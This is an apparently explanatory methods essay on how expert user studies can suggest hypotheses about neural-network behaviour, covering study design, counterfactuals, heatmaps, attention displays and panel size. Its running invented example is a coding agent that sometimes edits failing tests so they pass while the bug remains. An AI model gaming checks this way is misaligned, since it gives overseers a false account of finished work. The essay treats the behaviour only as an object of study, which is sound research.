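# Expert user studies as a source of hypotheses about neural-network behaviour

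## What expert studies can and cannot show about a neural network

An expert user study of a neural network is a small study in which experienced people examine what the network does and say why they think it does it. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many numbers, which are set during training without any accompanying explanation. Researchers therefore often study a network from the outside by varying the input, recording the output and looking for regularities. The experts may be experienced in the task the network performs, as radiologists or chess players are, or in building and studying networks. They can suggest possible explanations for the network's behaviour, but finding out whether an explanation is right takes a different kind of study.

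Researchers need a source of hypotheses to help them choose the few worth testing, because a neural network's behaviour can have a huge number of possible explanations. Suppose a coding agent (a language model that reads, writes and runs code) has the job of repairing programs that fail their tests, but occasionally edits the tests instead, so that they pass and the bug stays. A researcher who wants to know why could sort the tasks by programming language, program size, number of failing tests, wording of the instructions and many other properties. Twenty such properties, each reduced to yes or no, make just over a million combinations. Even if none of them affected the behaviour, and the researcher had enough data to test each one at the customary 5% significance level, around 50,000 would still look like causes.

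In the same invented example, suppose five software engineers who have worked with such agents for years read a few dozen traces, the step-by-step records of what the agent did on each task. All five remark that it seems to edit the tests when the error message is long. Their reading is an exploratory study, which looks for possible explanations without a fixed hypothesis to test. Their remark is a candidate explanation, an expert's account of why the network behaves as it does that is not yet in testable form. It doesn't specify how long the message must be or what the agent's behaviour is being compared with. It becomes a hypothesis once someone rewrites it so that a stated measurement could count against it. For example, the hypothesis could be that, on the same tasks, the agent edits the tests more often when the researcher pads the error message to 200 lines than when the message is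 ten lines long. A confirmatory test then takes that measurement, with the hypothesis, data and analysis fixed before anyone sees the results. It uses tasks whose traces the engineers have not read, because the data that suggested an idea cannot also test it.

### What experts add, and what their agreement is worth

An engineer who has reviewed thousands of bug fixes can tell which edits to a test in a trace are ordinary, since tests are sometimes wrong, and which are odd. She may notice a pattern that the researcher hasn't recorded. She can also name confounders, which are factors that occur alongside a suspected cause and could produce the effect without it. For example, she might point out that long error messages tend to come from bugs that involve many files, so an apparent effect of message length may be due to the difficulty of the bug.

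Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, interviewed ten practitioners with at least three years' experience in machine learning, nine of whom had met systematic errors in their own models. One had built a system for tracking hands on video and found that it tended to fail when a hand was at the edge of the screen. After investigating, this person attributed the failures to the training data, in which most hands were in the middle of the picture. Someone had to think of checking hand position, because an average accuracy score would not have revealed the pattern.

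The main part of that study shows how reliable such thinking is. The researchers trained a network to detect whether a person in a photograph is wearing glasses, and paid crowd workers to write 163 short reports on why it had failed on particular photographs. The ten practitioners then searched the reports for patterns. Seven of them proposed some version of the same pattern, that the glasses had thin, clear or missing rims.

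Agreement among seven of the ten participants is limited evidence about the network, because all ten worked from the same reports and eight got their ideas from the same on-screen map of them. Cabrera and colleagues interpret the overlap only as a sign that their software brings out the most common patterns in a set of reports. They also warn that the reports cover only the photographs the network got wrong, so it might do just as well on clear frames as on dark ones. Or the people with clear frames might all have been wearing their glasses low on the face, in which case the position of the glasses could be causing the errors.

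The number of experts who offer the same explanation can be misleading, because their remarks may not be independent. Suppose an expert has a 60% chance of offering an explanation if it is true, and a 30% chance if it is false but tempting. One remark then doubles the odds that the explanation is true, and five independent remarks multiply them by 32. But if the same conspicuous feature of the same traces prompted all five remarks, together they are worth about as much as one. Some remarks provide no evidence at all. Long error messages, for example, are conspicuous whether or not they affect the agent. If engineers would be just as likely to mention the length of the messages when it made no difference, their remarks do not change the odds, however many engineers are asked.

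Experts can lose their independence through shared training or a shared expectation of a particular fault, as well as through shared traces. In *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) apply to machine learning the organisational theorist Karl Weick's theory of how people make sense of surprising events. On this account, people offered several explanations choose the one that fits their identity, and their social setting affects what they single out. Once they have a plausible explanation, they tend not to keep looking for an accurate one. Kaur and colleagues derive these claims from the theory and illustrate them with vignettes, but do not measure them. The claims can therefore help identify where a bias might come from, but not estimate its size. They are still a concern for a study that recruits five people from one profession.

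### How often the explanations turn out to be right

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) is one of the few studies that checked what its participants said. The 15 participants were computer-science students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning or worked in the field, so they were trained but hardly experts with long experience. Each looked at twelve sets of twenty photographs in which an object-recognition network had made many errors. For each set, they wrote down what kind of picture the network fails on, such as "broccoli on pizza", which gave 180 descriptions in total.

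The researchers then gathered a sample of photographs that fitted each description and computed a gap:

gap = accuracy on all photographs of the object − accuracy on the photographs that fit the description

A description counted as correct if the gap was at least 20 percentage points. There were enough photographs to make the estimate for 136 of the descriptions, and 70 of those (51%) were correct. This percentage depends on the choice of a 20-point threshold. It is probably much better than choosing subgroups at random would achieve, but the descriptions are still far too unreliable to act on without checking them.

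A more serious problem for the organiser of an expert study is that descriptions that fit the photographs well were no more likely to be correct. Participants had marked how many of the twenty photographs matched their own description. Among descriptions that matched at least 15, 60% were correct, against 61% of all the descriptions in that comparison. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the software that assembled the sets looks for errors, so it can gather the snowy street scenes the network got wrong and leave out those it got right. A viewer then sees snow and failure together every time, and a description that mentions snow fits well. Similarly, an expert who reads only the traces in which the coding agent edited the tests can't tell whether a pattern in them is also common in the traces where it didn't.

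People also do not reliably see the same thing. Three participants looked at each set, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the sets that the software had assembled. For 30% of those sets, all three gave different descriptions. This disagreement makes a panel less useful for reaching a verdict but more useful for generating ideas, since a second or third viewer often brings a new one.

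### From looking to testing in four steps

*What Did My AI Learn?* (Cabrera, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) presents a four-step framework for how data scientists come to understand a model's behaviour.

People first collect instances, which are inputs paired with what the model did with them (traces, in the coding example). They then group the instances into schemas, such as traces that end in an edited test or traces where the agent ran the tests only once. From these groups they form hypotheses about what the model does and when. Finally, they assess the hypotheses against further evidence. "Hypothesis" has a looser meaning here than in the definition above, under which much of what a data scientist produces at the third step would count only as a candidate explanation.

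Expertise matters most at the second step, when users form their schemas. In *Set Visualizations for Comparing and Evaluating Machine Learning Models*, Panavas, Crnovrsanin and colleagues (2025) note that AIFinnity, the program built on the framework, leaves users to do this through extensive manual exploration. The exploration is slow, but it is also where someone who knows the field sees groupings that others would miss.

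The evidence for the framework is modest. Ten data scientists thought aloud while they used AIFinnity to choose between image-captioning models, and the researchers found that its workflow matched how the participants were thinking. Since the four steps were built into the program, watching people use their own tools would be a stronger test. The framework is still a useful description of the work because it shows how easily someone can stop after the third step, once they have a satisfying explanation.

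### What people believe, what is true, and what helps

A study in which experts examine a network's output may aim to find out what they believe about the network, whether those beliefs are true, or whether an explanation tool helps its users. An explanation tool is software that displays supposed reasons for an output or arranges outputs so that patterns stand out. Published studies often address more than one of these questions, and readers can easily mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

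Johnson and colleagues' data can be read in all three ways. The 180 descriptions record what participants believed, and the 51% concerns whether those beliefs were true. The study also evaluated tools by comparing two programs for sorting errors, Domino and PlaneSpot, with a random sample of failures. Participants found the sets from both programs easier to describe than the random failures, but only Domino led to significantly more correct descriptions (73%, against 35% for the random sample). PlaneSpot's improvement, to 49%, could have been due to chance. A tool can therefore make people feel they understand something without making them right more often. Citing earlier research, Kaur and colleagues report that access to explanation tools often leads people to trust a model too much.

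Panavas and colleagues found that people did better on comparison tasks, and with less mental effort, using the team's own display than using an established one. This is a finding about displays, and no claim about why a particular network fails follows from it.

The glasses study retrained its detector with 673 extra pictures of the kinds the practitioners had named. At almost every training-set size, this detector did better than one retrained with 644 ordinary extra pictures, so the practitioners' hypotheses had some merit. But the 673 pictures included both clear frames and covered faces, so the gain doesn't show whether clear frames, covered faces or both had caused failures.

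### How sharp the line should be

Researchers disagree about how strictly to separate exploratory from confirmatory research. *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025), a set of guidelines for people who study how to choose and tune algorithms, tells researchers to decide at the start whether a project is exploratory or confirmatory. The usual argument for such strictness is that it guards against HARKing (hypothesising after the results are known), in which a researcher notices a pattern, finds a theory to fit it, and reports the theory as though it had come first. *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields* (Lange, Wilcke and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can happen without bad intent, through hindsight alone. Readers then put more confidence in the finding than the evidence supports. The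 standard remedy is preregistration, a dated record of the hypothesis, data and analysis, made before the test is run.

Without such a record, outsiders can rarely tell whether a result is exploratory or confirmatory. Lange and colleagues reviewed 115 recent biostatistics articles that evaluated statistical methods on simulated or real data. None described any part of its research as exploratory or confirmatory, and only one stated explicit hypotheses.

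A second reason to distinguish exploratory studies from confirmatory tests is that holding both to the same standard would harm both. An exploratory study should miss as little as possible, even if it produces false leads, while a confirmatory test should let few false claims through. If a week of sessions with experts produced twenty candidate explanations and half were wrong, that would be a respectable result, but the same error rate would be unacceptable among findings presented as confirmed.

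In practice, however, expert users often form and test hypotheses together. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) describes a loop in which they start from a hunch based on their knowledge of the field, search the data, interpret what they find and form new hypotheses, though some start by browsing until something surprises them. An engineer who suspects that the length of the error message matters and opens the next trace to check is already loosely testing her idea, and it would make no sense to stop her. Lange and colleagues, despite their worries about HARKing, suggest treating exploration and confirmation as ends of a continuum and accept that a single study may contain both.

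The two sides disagree much less when the label "exploratory" or "confirmatory" is applied to each claim and the data behind it, rather than to a whole project. A project can alternate between exploring and testing many times, and readers can still check whether the researchers fixed the hypothesis and analysis for a given claim before they saw the data that support it. The engineer's look at the next trace fails that test because she can change what counts as "long" while she reads. Running a significance test on her traces afterwards would not change this, since Lange and colleagues say explicitly that a statistical test does not by itself make a study confirmatory. The strict side seems right on this point, and explorers can accept it without giving up anything except calling their findings confirmed.

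The work then goes in this order, with as many returns to earlier steps as the exploration needs until the plan for the test is on record:

1. Choose the behaviour to explain and the material the experts will see, successes as well as failures.
2. Choose the experts, note which kind of practice they have, and record what each one thinks before they hear each other.
3. Sort their remarks into candidate explanations, and keep the rival ones and the confounders.
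4. Rewrite the most promising as hypotheses that a measurement could reject.
5. Preregister the hypotheses, data and analysis, and run the confirmatory test on new data.

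## Choosing what the experts look at

Experts can explain a network only from what they see of it, so the choice of material limits which explanations they can propose. The material can range from a set of inputs with the network's outputs to a map of the calculations inside it. It is usually better to start with inputs and outputs, because experts already know how to read them and there is less evidence than one might expect that more elaborate displays help people find the right explanation.

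### Random samples and selected failures

A random sample of outputs shows what a network ordinarily does and how often. For instance, researchers gave a chess champion a random sample of games by AlphaZero, a chess-playing network. But a random sample may miss rare behaviour altogether. If the invented coding agent edits the tests on 2% of its tasks, the chance that 50 random traces contain no example is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%.

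A researcher can avoid this by showing the experts only the traces where the agent edited the tests, but then the experts have no other traces to compare them with. Suppose the agent in the invented example has worked on 200 tasks and edited the tests on 40 of them.

| | Long error message | Short error message | Share with a long message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent edited the tests | 24 | 16 | 60% |
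| Agent repaired the code | 96 | 64 | 60% |

The agent edited the tests on 24 of the 120 tasks with long error messages and on 16 of the 80 with short ones, which is 20% in both cases. Long messages were therefore just as common when the agent repaired the code. An engineer who reads only the 40 failures can't see this. Most of them have a long message, and the engineer could easily attribute them to the agent losing track of a long message and settling for the easier fix.

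A set of failures can also include cases where the network was right and the label was wrong, which would leave an expert trying to explain an error the network didn't make. *T3-Vis* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes a program for inspecting language networks, which some of the team used to study a network that sorts documents by topic. Many of the apparent errors that lay far from the correctly sorted documents on the program's map were mistakes by the people who had labelled the data.

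*TACRED Revisited* (2020) considers a network's failures alongside its successes. It examines networks that read a sentence and name the relation between two people, places or organisations in it. If a network seems to make more mistakes when the sentence mentions a third name of the same type, the researchers gather every sentence with such a name, including those the network got right, and check whether the error rate is above average. Some of Johnson and colleagues' participants similarly asked to see more than the twenty photographs in each set, one of them to check a description.

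### Matching successes with failures

If the experts see equal numbers of successes and failures, they also need to know how often the invented agent actually fails. Otherwise, they might think it edits the tests on half its tasks, when it does so on a fifth.

Which successes the experts see also matters. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) compared successful and failed traces from three coding agents and found that the failed ones were longer in every comparison, by between 12.6% and 82.5%. Hard tasks take every agent longer, and agents fail on them more often, so difficulty could produce this pattern even if wandering did no harm. Experts who read both sets of traces might still conclude that wandering makes agents fail. Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026), in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, found the same pattern in each of 19 agents, but they also compared traces from the same task. On the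 416 tasks that some agents solved and others didn't, the successful agents took more steps on average (44.0, against 39.6).

The same-task comparison also has a weakness. It compares different agents, and the more capable ones may simply take more steps. A researcher studying one agent can get a closer match by running it several times on the same task and pairing a run in which it edited the tests with one in which it didn't.

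But matching hides whatever the researcher has matched on. Both runs in such a pair start from the same error message, so engineers who saw only these pairs would have no reason to suspect that its length matters. They would notice differences in what the agent did, such as whether it read the source code before its first edit. To let engineers find explanations based on the task, the researcher should also pair runs on different tasks of similar difficulty, for example bugs in the same project that involve the same number of files.

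Runs labelled "success" can also be very different from one another. *Failure as a Process* (2026) cites an earlier project, AgentLens, which found that many passing runs succeed through brittle trial and error. If the experts know only that a run passed, they may mistake a lucky run for good practice.

### Two versions side by side

Two versions of a network can differ on the same inputs in ways their overall scores don't show. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) analysed 143,209 traces and found that agents with nearly equal success could work in reproducibly different ways. Mehtiyev and Assunção describe two language models, Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-4, working on the same one-line bug in the same framework, the program that gives a model its tools and instructions. Claude 4 Sonnet took 37 steps, in which it reproduced the bug, made one edit, checked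 it several times and succeeded. GPT-4 took 36 steps, in which it repeatedly edited the code, produced 28 syntax errors, never ran the project's tests and failed.

Experts who look at such a comparison will tend to overlook anything both versions do. They also can't tell where a difference comes from if the versions differ in more than one respect. In Mehtiyev and Assunção's data, success rates within one framework varied by 51.5 percentage points across six models, while Claude 4 Sonnet's rate differed by only 3.8 points between that framework and another. An expert comparing two agents with different models and different frameworks could easily attribute to the framework a difference that came from the model.

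### Counterfactual pairs

A counterfactual pair is two inputs made as alike as possible except in what changes the network's output. If the input is text, a researcher can write the second version by hand. With images, a program can generate it, as StylEx does for medical pictures, or the researcher can morph one face into another.

Comparing such pairs is close to running a test. After grouping the sentences with a distracting name, the *TACRED Revisited* team replaced the name and checked whether the network's answer changed. Language models need several runs per input, because their output can vary from one run to the next. In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (2026), a model traced each step of a short random-number program correctly, but then gave the wrong range for the result about 87% of the time. The study edits the input, measures how much that rate changes, and records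 which edits changed it and which did not. Experts should see both kinds of edit, for the same reason that they should see successes as well as failures.

People can read too much into a pair. Seven participants in *Explanation Navigator* (2026) assumed that the features in the smallest change that would alter a decision were the most important ones for the original decision, but they need not be. Ten extra lines of error message might tip a borderline case even if the invented agent's choice depended mainly on the wording of the task. People may also learn little from seeing a single altered value. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), people who saw counterfactuals of that kind did not understand the model significantly better than people who saw only its predictions, whereas people who saw intervals did. It therefore seems wise to show several pairs with edits of different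 sizes.

### Heatmaps

A heatmap, or saliency map, colours the regions of an image that supposedly influenced the network's output most. If the map is accurate, it helps an expert find those regions quickly. But a map can mark a tumour while the network relies on something else, as *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026) points out. Even an accurate map shows only which regions influenced the output. If it highlights a patch of skin, the network could be responding to the colour, the texture or the outline.

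Heatmaps often disagree with specialists. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) checked whether the hottest point of the heatmap lay inside the area radiologists had outlined for 520 findings on chest X-rays. It did for 57.5% of the findings with one network and 38.1% with another, while radiologists who marked a single point hit the area 88.8% of the time. A miss might mean the map is wrong, or that the map is right and the network relies on something a radiologist would ignore. Researchers run expert studies to find the second kind of miss, but they can't distinguish it from the first using the map alone.

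The seven radiologists in *Multimodal Attention-Aware Fusion for Diagnosing Distal Myopathy* (2025) complained of "very broad and generic" highlights, which gave them little to interpret. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that people were worse at predicting a network's decisions with uninformative explanations than with none.

### An experiment with planted biases

Different kinds of material to show people are usually hard to compare, because nobody knows the true explanation that people ought to find. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?*, avoided this problem by planting the biases themselves. They generated pictures of two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each made of eight blocks. One pair of legs points inwards on a Peeky and outwards on a Stretchy, with a narrow overlap in which the legs could belong to either animal.

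Within the overlap, the researchers made Stretchies more often red and Peekies more often blue, so that a network could use colour in these doubtful cases. They also made the blocks of clear Peekies mostly cubic and those of clear Stretchies mostly round, but this gave the network no information beyond what it could get from the legs. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the kind of animal.

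A network may not pick up every bias in its training data, so the researchers changed one attribute at a time and recorded how often the trained network's answer flipped. Changing the legs flipped 41.7% of answers, colour 7.1%, block shape 3.9% and background 2.6%. Shape and background had similar flip rates, but changing the shape moved the network's score in a fairly consistent direction, whereas changing the background moved it randomly. The correct answer was therefore that legs, colour and shape mattered and background and posture didn't.

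The team preregistered two online studies in which participants rated each of the five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the network, so guessing would be right half the time. The first study (N=50) showed 50 pictures in a plain grid of five columns. The columns ran from very confident classifications as one animal, through uncertain cases, to very confident classifications as the other. The researchers excluded seven people whose written answers showed copying or serious misunderstanding. Of the remaining 43, 86% recognised that the legs mattered, but only 49% recognised that colour did, which left room for a better display.

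The second study (N=240) assigned people at random to one of three displays. One was the same plain grid. Another showed counterfactuals, in which each row was a single animal altered step by step to move the network from one answer towards the other. The third showed concepts, which are patterns that a program had found in the network's internal activity, illustrated by example pictures with the relevant regions highlighted. After exclusions, 192 people remained, with these shares of correct answers:

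| Attribute | Plain grid | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

People who saw the concepts did much worse than people who saw inputs with the network's predictions, and worse than chance on every attribute. The exclusions are unlikely to explain this, because the concept group lost the most people (21 of 80, against 9 of 80 in the grid group) and the most confused people were the most likely to be excluded. Many participants expected a relevant feature to be highlighted completely and consistently, but the highlighting often covered the whole animal, so they couldn't separate its colour from its shape.

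The small overall advantage of counterfactuals over the grid could easily be due to chance (P=0.44). Counterfactuals helped people recognise that legs and colour mattered, but they also led more people to think, wrongly, that the background did. The researchers had not preregistered these comparisons by attribute, though they corrected them for multiple testing. They found that the method used to alter the animals had also changed the background slightly, which probably explains the background errors. Of the 21 participants who mentioned noticing this change, 12 concluded that the background was relevant. Anyone who makes counterfactual pairs should therefore check them for unintended changes.

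The results give good reason to start with ordinary inputs arranged by the network's output, including the doubtful cases. This takes little effort, and a more elaborate display should replace it only if it works better. It also helps to warn participants that a real cause may appear only as a tendency, since most of those who expected every picture to fit the pattern missed the colour bias.

The participants, however, were people with academic degrees, recruited online, who learned about the animals from short videos; they were not domain experts. Sixt and colleagues used invented animals so that prior knowledge would not interfere, but an expert study depends on prior knowledge. Participants also judged attributes that the researchers had listed, whereas an engineer reading traces has to think of the attribute herself. The experiment doesn't show which material helps with that. An organiser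 can find out by borrowing the design as a positive control, which checks whether a method can detect a known cause. If experts can't find a planted bias with the planned material, they will probably struggle to find a natural one.

### Displays of attention

Researchers who study networks often want to look inside them. Many of their displays show attention, a mechanism in the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer represents each word as a list of numbers, and its attention heads move information between words. For each word, a head computes one list called a query (*q*) and another called a key (*k*), both of length *d*. The share of word *i*'s attention that goes to word *j* is

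attention(i, j) = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

where the sum runs over all the words *m* that word *i* can attend to. The shares add up to 1, so a program can draw them as lines of varying strength between words.

Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023) built AttentionViz, a program that maps the queries and keys from many sentences or images at once. To learn what it should do, they interviewed four doctoral students and a professor, all machine-learning researchers. All five wanted to understand what different attention heads do. Three thought that comparing heads would help them remove or edit parts of a network, and four wanted to spot irregularities. One, who begins research by generating hypotheses, said that "visualization can help formulate hypotheses to test".

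Yeh and colleagues later demonstrated the program to two of the five and two other researchers. One of them doubted the spirals on the maps because squeezing many dimensions into two distorts the data, and asked, "How do I know if I can trust what I see?" Some of the 20 language researchers in a focus group for *T3-Vis* had the same worry.

A more basic objection is that even an undistorted display of attention patterns need not show what drives the output. Kadem and Zheng (2026) review the dispute in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*. Jain and Wallace showed in 2019 that very different attention patterns could produce identical predictions. In the same year, Serrano and Smith found that removing the words with the most attention often made little difference, while removing words with little attention sometimes caused severe failures. Part of the reason may be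 that the attention formula gives the strength of the connection between two words, but not what information passes between them or how the network uses it afterwards.

Kadem and Zheng accept that attention patterns may look sensible to people without reflecting how the network reaches its output, but they consider the patterns useful for generating hypotheses, which researchers can then test by removing heads. In a small example from Yeh and colleagues, one head on their map of an image network seemed to connect each patch of a picture only to itself. They examined the numbers that produce the head's queries and keys and found that the two sets were strongly correlated (0.94), as expected if the head works this way.

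This reply seems right but doesn't establish much, because many things can suggest a hypothesis, and the interviews don't show that attention displays suggest better ones than plain inputs and outputs do. Experts in the network's task usually don't need the displays, but experts in building networks may well find them useful. It's better if they see the displays after writing down what they think from the inputs and outputs alone.

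### Setting data aside before anyone looks

Before anyone reads the outputs, the researcher should randomly split the data into an open part, which supplies all the experts' material, and a closed part for the confirmatory test. The data should be split by unit of analysis, meaning whatever counts as one independent observation. In the invented example the unit is the task, so all the traces from one task belong in the same part. New runs on tasks the experts have already seen don't count as new data, because they start from the same error messages.

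Most of the data can stay closed, since experts will read only a few dozen traces. If the agent edits the tests on 5% of tasks, 1,000 closed tasks will contain about 50 cases. A program may count these cases to make sure there are enough, as long as it doesn't break the count down by message length or any other suspected cause. If someone opens a closed trace, even to settle an argument during a session, its task moves permanently to the open part. The researcher should save a dated list of the closed tasks so that the preregistration can refer to it.

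## Choosing the experts and running the sessions

What experts say about a set of traces depends on who they are and what the researcher asks them. A study can recruit task experts, machine-learning researchers or both, and each group tends to overlook things the other would notice.

### What each kind of expert notices

A task expert can tell when an output breaks the rules of the task. Researchers at Oregon State University built an AI agent that plays a simplified version of the strategy game StarCraft II, in which two players buy troops and try to destroy each other's bases. The agent predicts how the game might continue before it chooses a move, and the researchers displayed some of these predictions as a branching diagram. Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, asked people who played such games but had never taken an AI course to find problems in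 the diagram. One participant noticed that the agent had predicted a badly damaged base would return to full health, which cannot happen in the game.

Game players can be wrong about how the agent chose a move. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier study with the same game, in which several players felt certain they had recognised the agent's long-term plan. But the agent looked only two states ahead, so the diagram couldn't have shown them one. A software engineer might similarly read a trace from the invented coding agent as a deliberate attempt to hide a bug. Task experts therefore need a short explanation of the network's input and how it produces an output, without any hint of what the researcher suspects.

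Machine-learning practitioners have the opposite difficulty, as a study from Delft University of Technology illustrates. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) gave 18 practitioners an hour each with a network that identifies ten species of bird. The researchers had planted faults in the network through its training pictures. For example, all the training pictures of gila woodpeckers, and no others, contained a cactus, so the network learned to look for the cactus. Some faults caused visible errors, but others did not because the test pictures had the same peculiarity as the training pictures. The network recognised hooded mergansers by the water around them and still identified them correctly.

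Participants scored one point for identifying a fault and a suitable remedy, and half a point for a fault alone. They averaged 3.5 points, and some experienced participants reached seven. Their technical knowledge helped them suggest causes that a birdwatcher might not think of, such as a picture resolution too low to distinguish similar species. But none of them knew much about birds, and they found it hard to name the features that a heatmap highlighted, so the team had to supply a page on how to recognise each species.

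More experience with image networks did not always help participants find faults. Three of the seven most experienced participants found one fault or none, because they didn't want to search by examining the features the network used. Those with little experience who found one or none didn't know where to start. Participants at every level looked mainly for visible errors. They did not think to look for right answers reached for the wrong reasons unless the researchers prompted them, although some found one by accident. The average of 3.5 faults includes those found with help, because the researchers discussed four particular failures with each person after a period of free exploration.

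Technical experts also need some knowledge of the task. *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (2021) describes a team of AI experts and developers who looked for flaws in a strategy-game agent by checking a diagram of its predictions against common sense, which is much the same work the game players did.

A mixed panel could combine domain knowledge with knowledge of machine learning. Frandzel (2022), in *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks*, mentions a network that was trained to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays and relied partly on a large letter R, which marks the right side of the image. A radiologist would recognise the letter as a routine marker, and a machine-learning researcher would know that networks often rely on such incidental features of their training data. Together they might work out why the marker was more common in one group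 of patients.

None of these studies tested a mixed group, however, and such a group could easily go wrong. A radiologist may defer to the researcher on anything that sounds technical, and the researcher may defer to the radiologist on anything medical, even when the other is only guessing. It seems safer to recruit both kinds of expert, hold separate sessions and combine their remarks afterwards. If there is money for only one kind, task experts are the better choice for working out which feature of the input matters, and machine-learning researchers for working out how training could have produced the behaviour. A panel can also include people from outside both fields, such as the social scientists in the medical-image study described later.

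### How many experts to recruit

Research on software testing offers a formula for the number of experts. Suppose that one expert has a chance *p* of noticing a particular pattern. The chance that she misses it is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* experts all miss it, if they work independently, is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one of them notices it is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

*A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems* (Nielsen and Landauer, 1993) found that a model of this kind fitted 11 studies in which users or specialist evaluators looked for problems in software. In *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, Nielsen (2000) gave 31% as the typical value of *p*, averaged over many projects. With that value, the model predicts that five people will find 84% of the problems. Nielsen advised testing no more than five users at a time.

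The result depends heavily on *p*. If each expert has only a 10% chance of noticing a pattern, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five experts will notice it, and reaching 80% takes 16 experts. Patterns that only a few specialists would recognise could easily be this hard to notice, and they are often the ones a researcher needs experts to find.

The formula also assumes that *p* is the same for every pattern and every expert. Suppose experts have a 60% chance of noticing half the patterns and a 2% chance of noticing the other half. The average is still 31%, but five experts would find 99% of the easy patterns and 10% of the hard ones, or about 54% overall. *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?*, a page by the consultancy MeasuringU, accordingly limits the claim to the more obvious problems, those that affect more than a third of users.

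The formula also assumes that the experts' observations are independent. Five engineers from the same team will notice much the same things, so the fifth adds less than the formula predicts.

Critics of the five-user rule have shown how much the results depend on which users are chosen. *Beyond the five-user assumption* (2003) reports a test with 60 users, from which the researcher drew random sets. Some sets of five found 99% of the problems and others only 55%. The worst set of ten found 80%, and the worst set of twenty found 95%. *Why and when five test users aren’t enough* argues that the formula makes unwarranted assumptions about differences between individuals. When its authors re-examined some of their own data, the formula held for a simple count of problems but could have been highly misleading once they considered frequency and severity.

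The disagreement is smaller than the slogan suggests, because Nielsen recommended running as many small tests as the budget allows, with five users in each. Five experts are also a reasonable first round for a study of a network, but too few for the whole study. The researcher can change the traces or the questions before inviting more experts, and stop when new sessions no longer add categories to the codebook (saturation).

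Nielsen and Landauer's suggestion of estimating *p* from the first round to calculate how much is left to find gives too high a value for *p*, because the count leaves out patterns that nobody noticed. If the true value is 10%, a pattern noticed by at least one of five experts will, on average, have been noticed by about 24% of them. With *p* at 24%, the formula gives about 75% of the patterns as found, when the five experts have found 41%.

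Whatever the value of *p*, explanations also differ from software problems because they can be false. A user who gets stuck on a web page has found a problem, at least for that user, but an expert who thinks long error messages make an agent edit its tests may be wrong. Additional experts bring more false explanations as well as more true ones, so a larger panel increases the need for testing.

### Thinking aloud, interviews and observation

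In a think-aloud session, the expert says what she is thinking while she examines the material. The usual justification comes from the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon, who argued that people can report what they are currently attending to without much effect on their thinking, apart from slowing it down. This holds only if the researcher doesn't ask for reasons, since explaining a thought can change the next one. The researcher should therefore say little more than "keep talking". Thinking aloud gives the researcher a record of what the expert looked at, in what order, and what ideas she had, including those she dropped. It works less well for judgements she makes too quickly to put into words.

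Two other psychologists, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, gave reasons to distrust what people say about the causes of their behaviour. In one experiment, shoppers chose between identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. When asked, they denied that position had influenced them. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with a plausible theory instead of reporting what happened in their minds.

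Their doubts apply less directly to a study of a network, because the researcher wants to learn more about the network than about the expert. An engineer could be wrong about what led her to suspect that the length of error messages affects the network's behaviour, and still be right that it does. But if she was reacting to something else that she can't name, such as the number of files in the task, the researcher would test the wrong thing. It helps to ask her to point to the exact line that made her suspicious.

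In a semi-structured interview, the researcher works from a fixed list of topics but can follow up on the answers. The interview can draw on years of experience, far more than anyone could observe in an hour. However, experts will remember striking failures better than ordinary successes, and they may describe their work as tidier or more hurried than it is. Before building their tool, Balayn and colleagues asked practitioners how they would investigate a hypothetical network, and most left out checking their ideas. Practitioners who later used the tool checked more often. Balayn and colleagues attribute this to the variety of explanations the tool displayed, but people may also omit steps when they describe work they aren't doing at the time.

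Watching experts use a tool reveals such differences. The Oregon State researchers recorded participants' screens in one study and found that 10 of 21 never did more than move around the diagram and zoom in, though they could have expanded it to see other moves. A researcher who plans to give experts a searchable collection of traces should assume that about half of them may look only at the first screen. Observation shows what people did but not why. An expert who spends a long time on one trace may be interested or confused, so the researcher has to ask afterwards.

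### After-action review

The Oregon State team combined several of these methods in a more structured session, adapted from the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s to debrief soldiers after an exercise. In the AI version, a facilitator first explains the rules of the evaluation and the agent's goal. For each decision, the participant then says what should happen, watches what the agent does, describes it, suggests why it happened and says what she would change. At the end, she sums up what she has learned.

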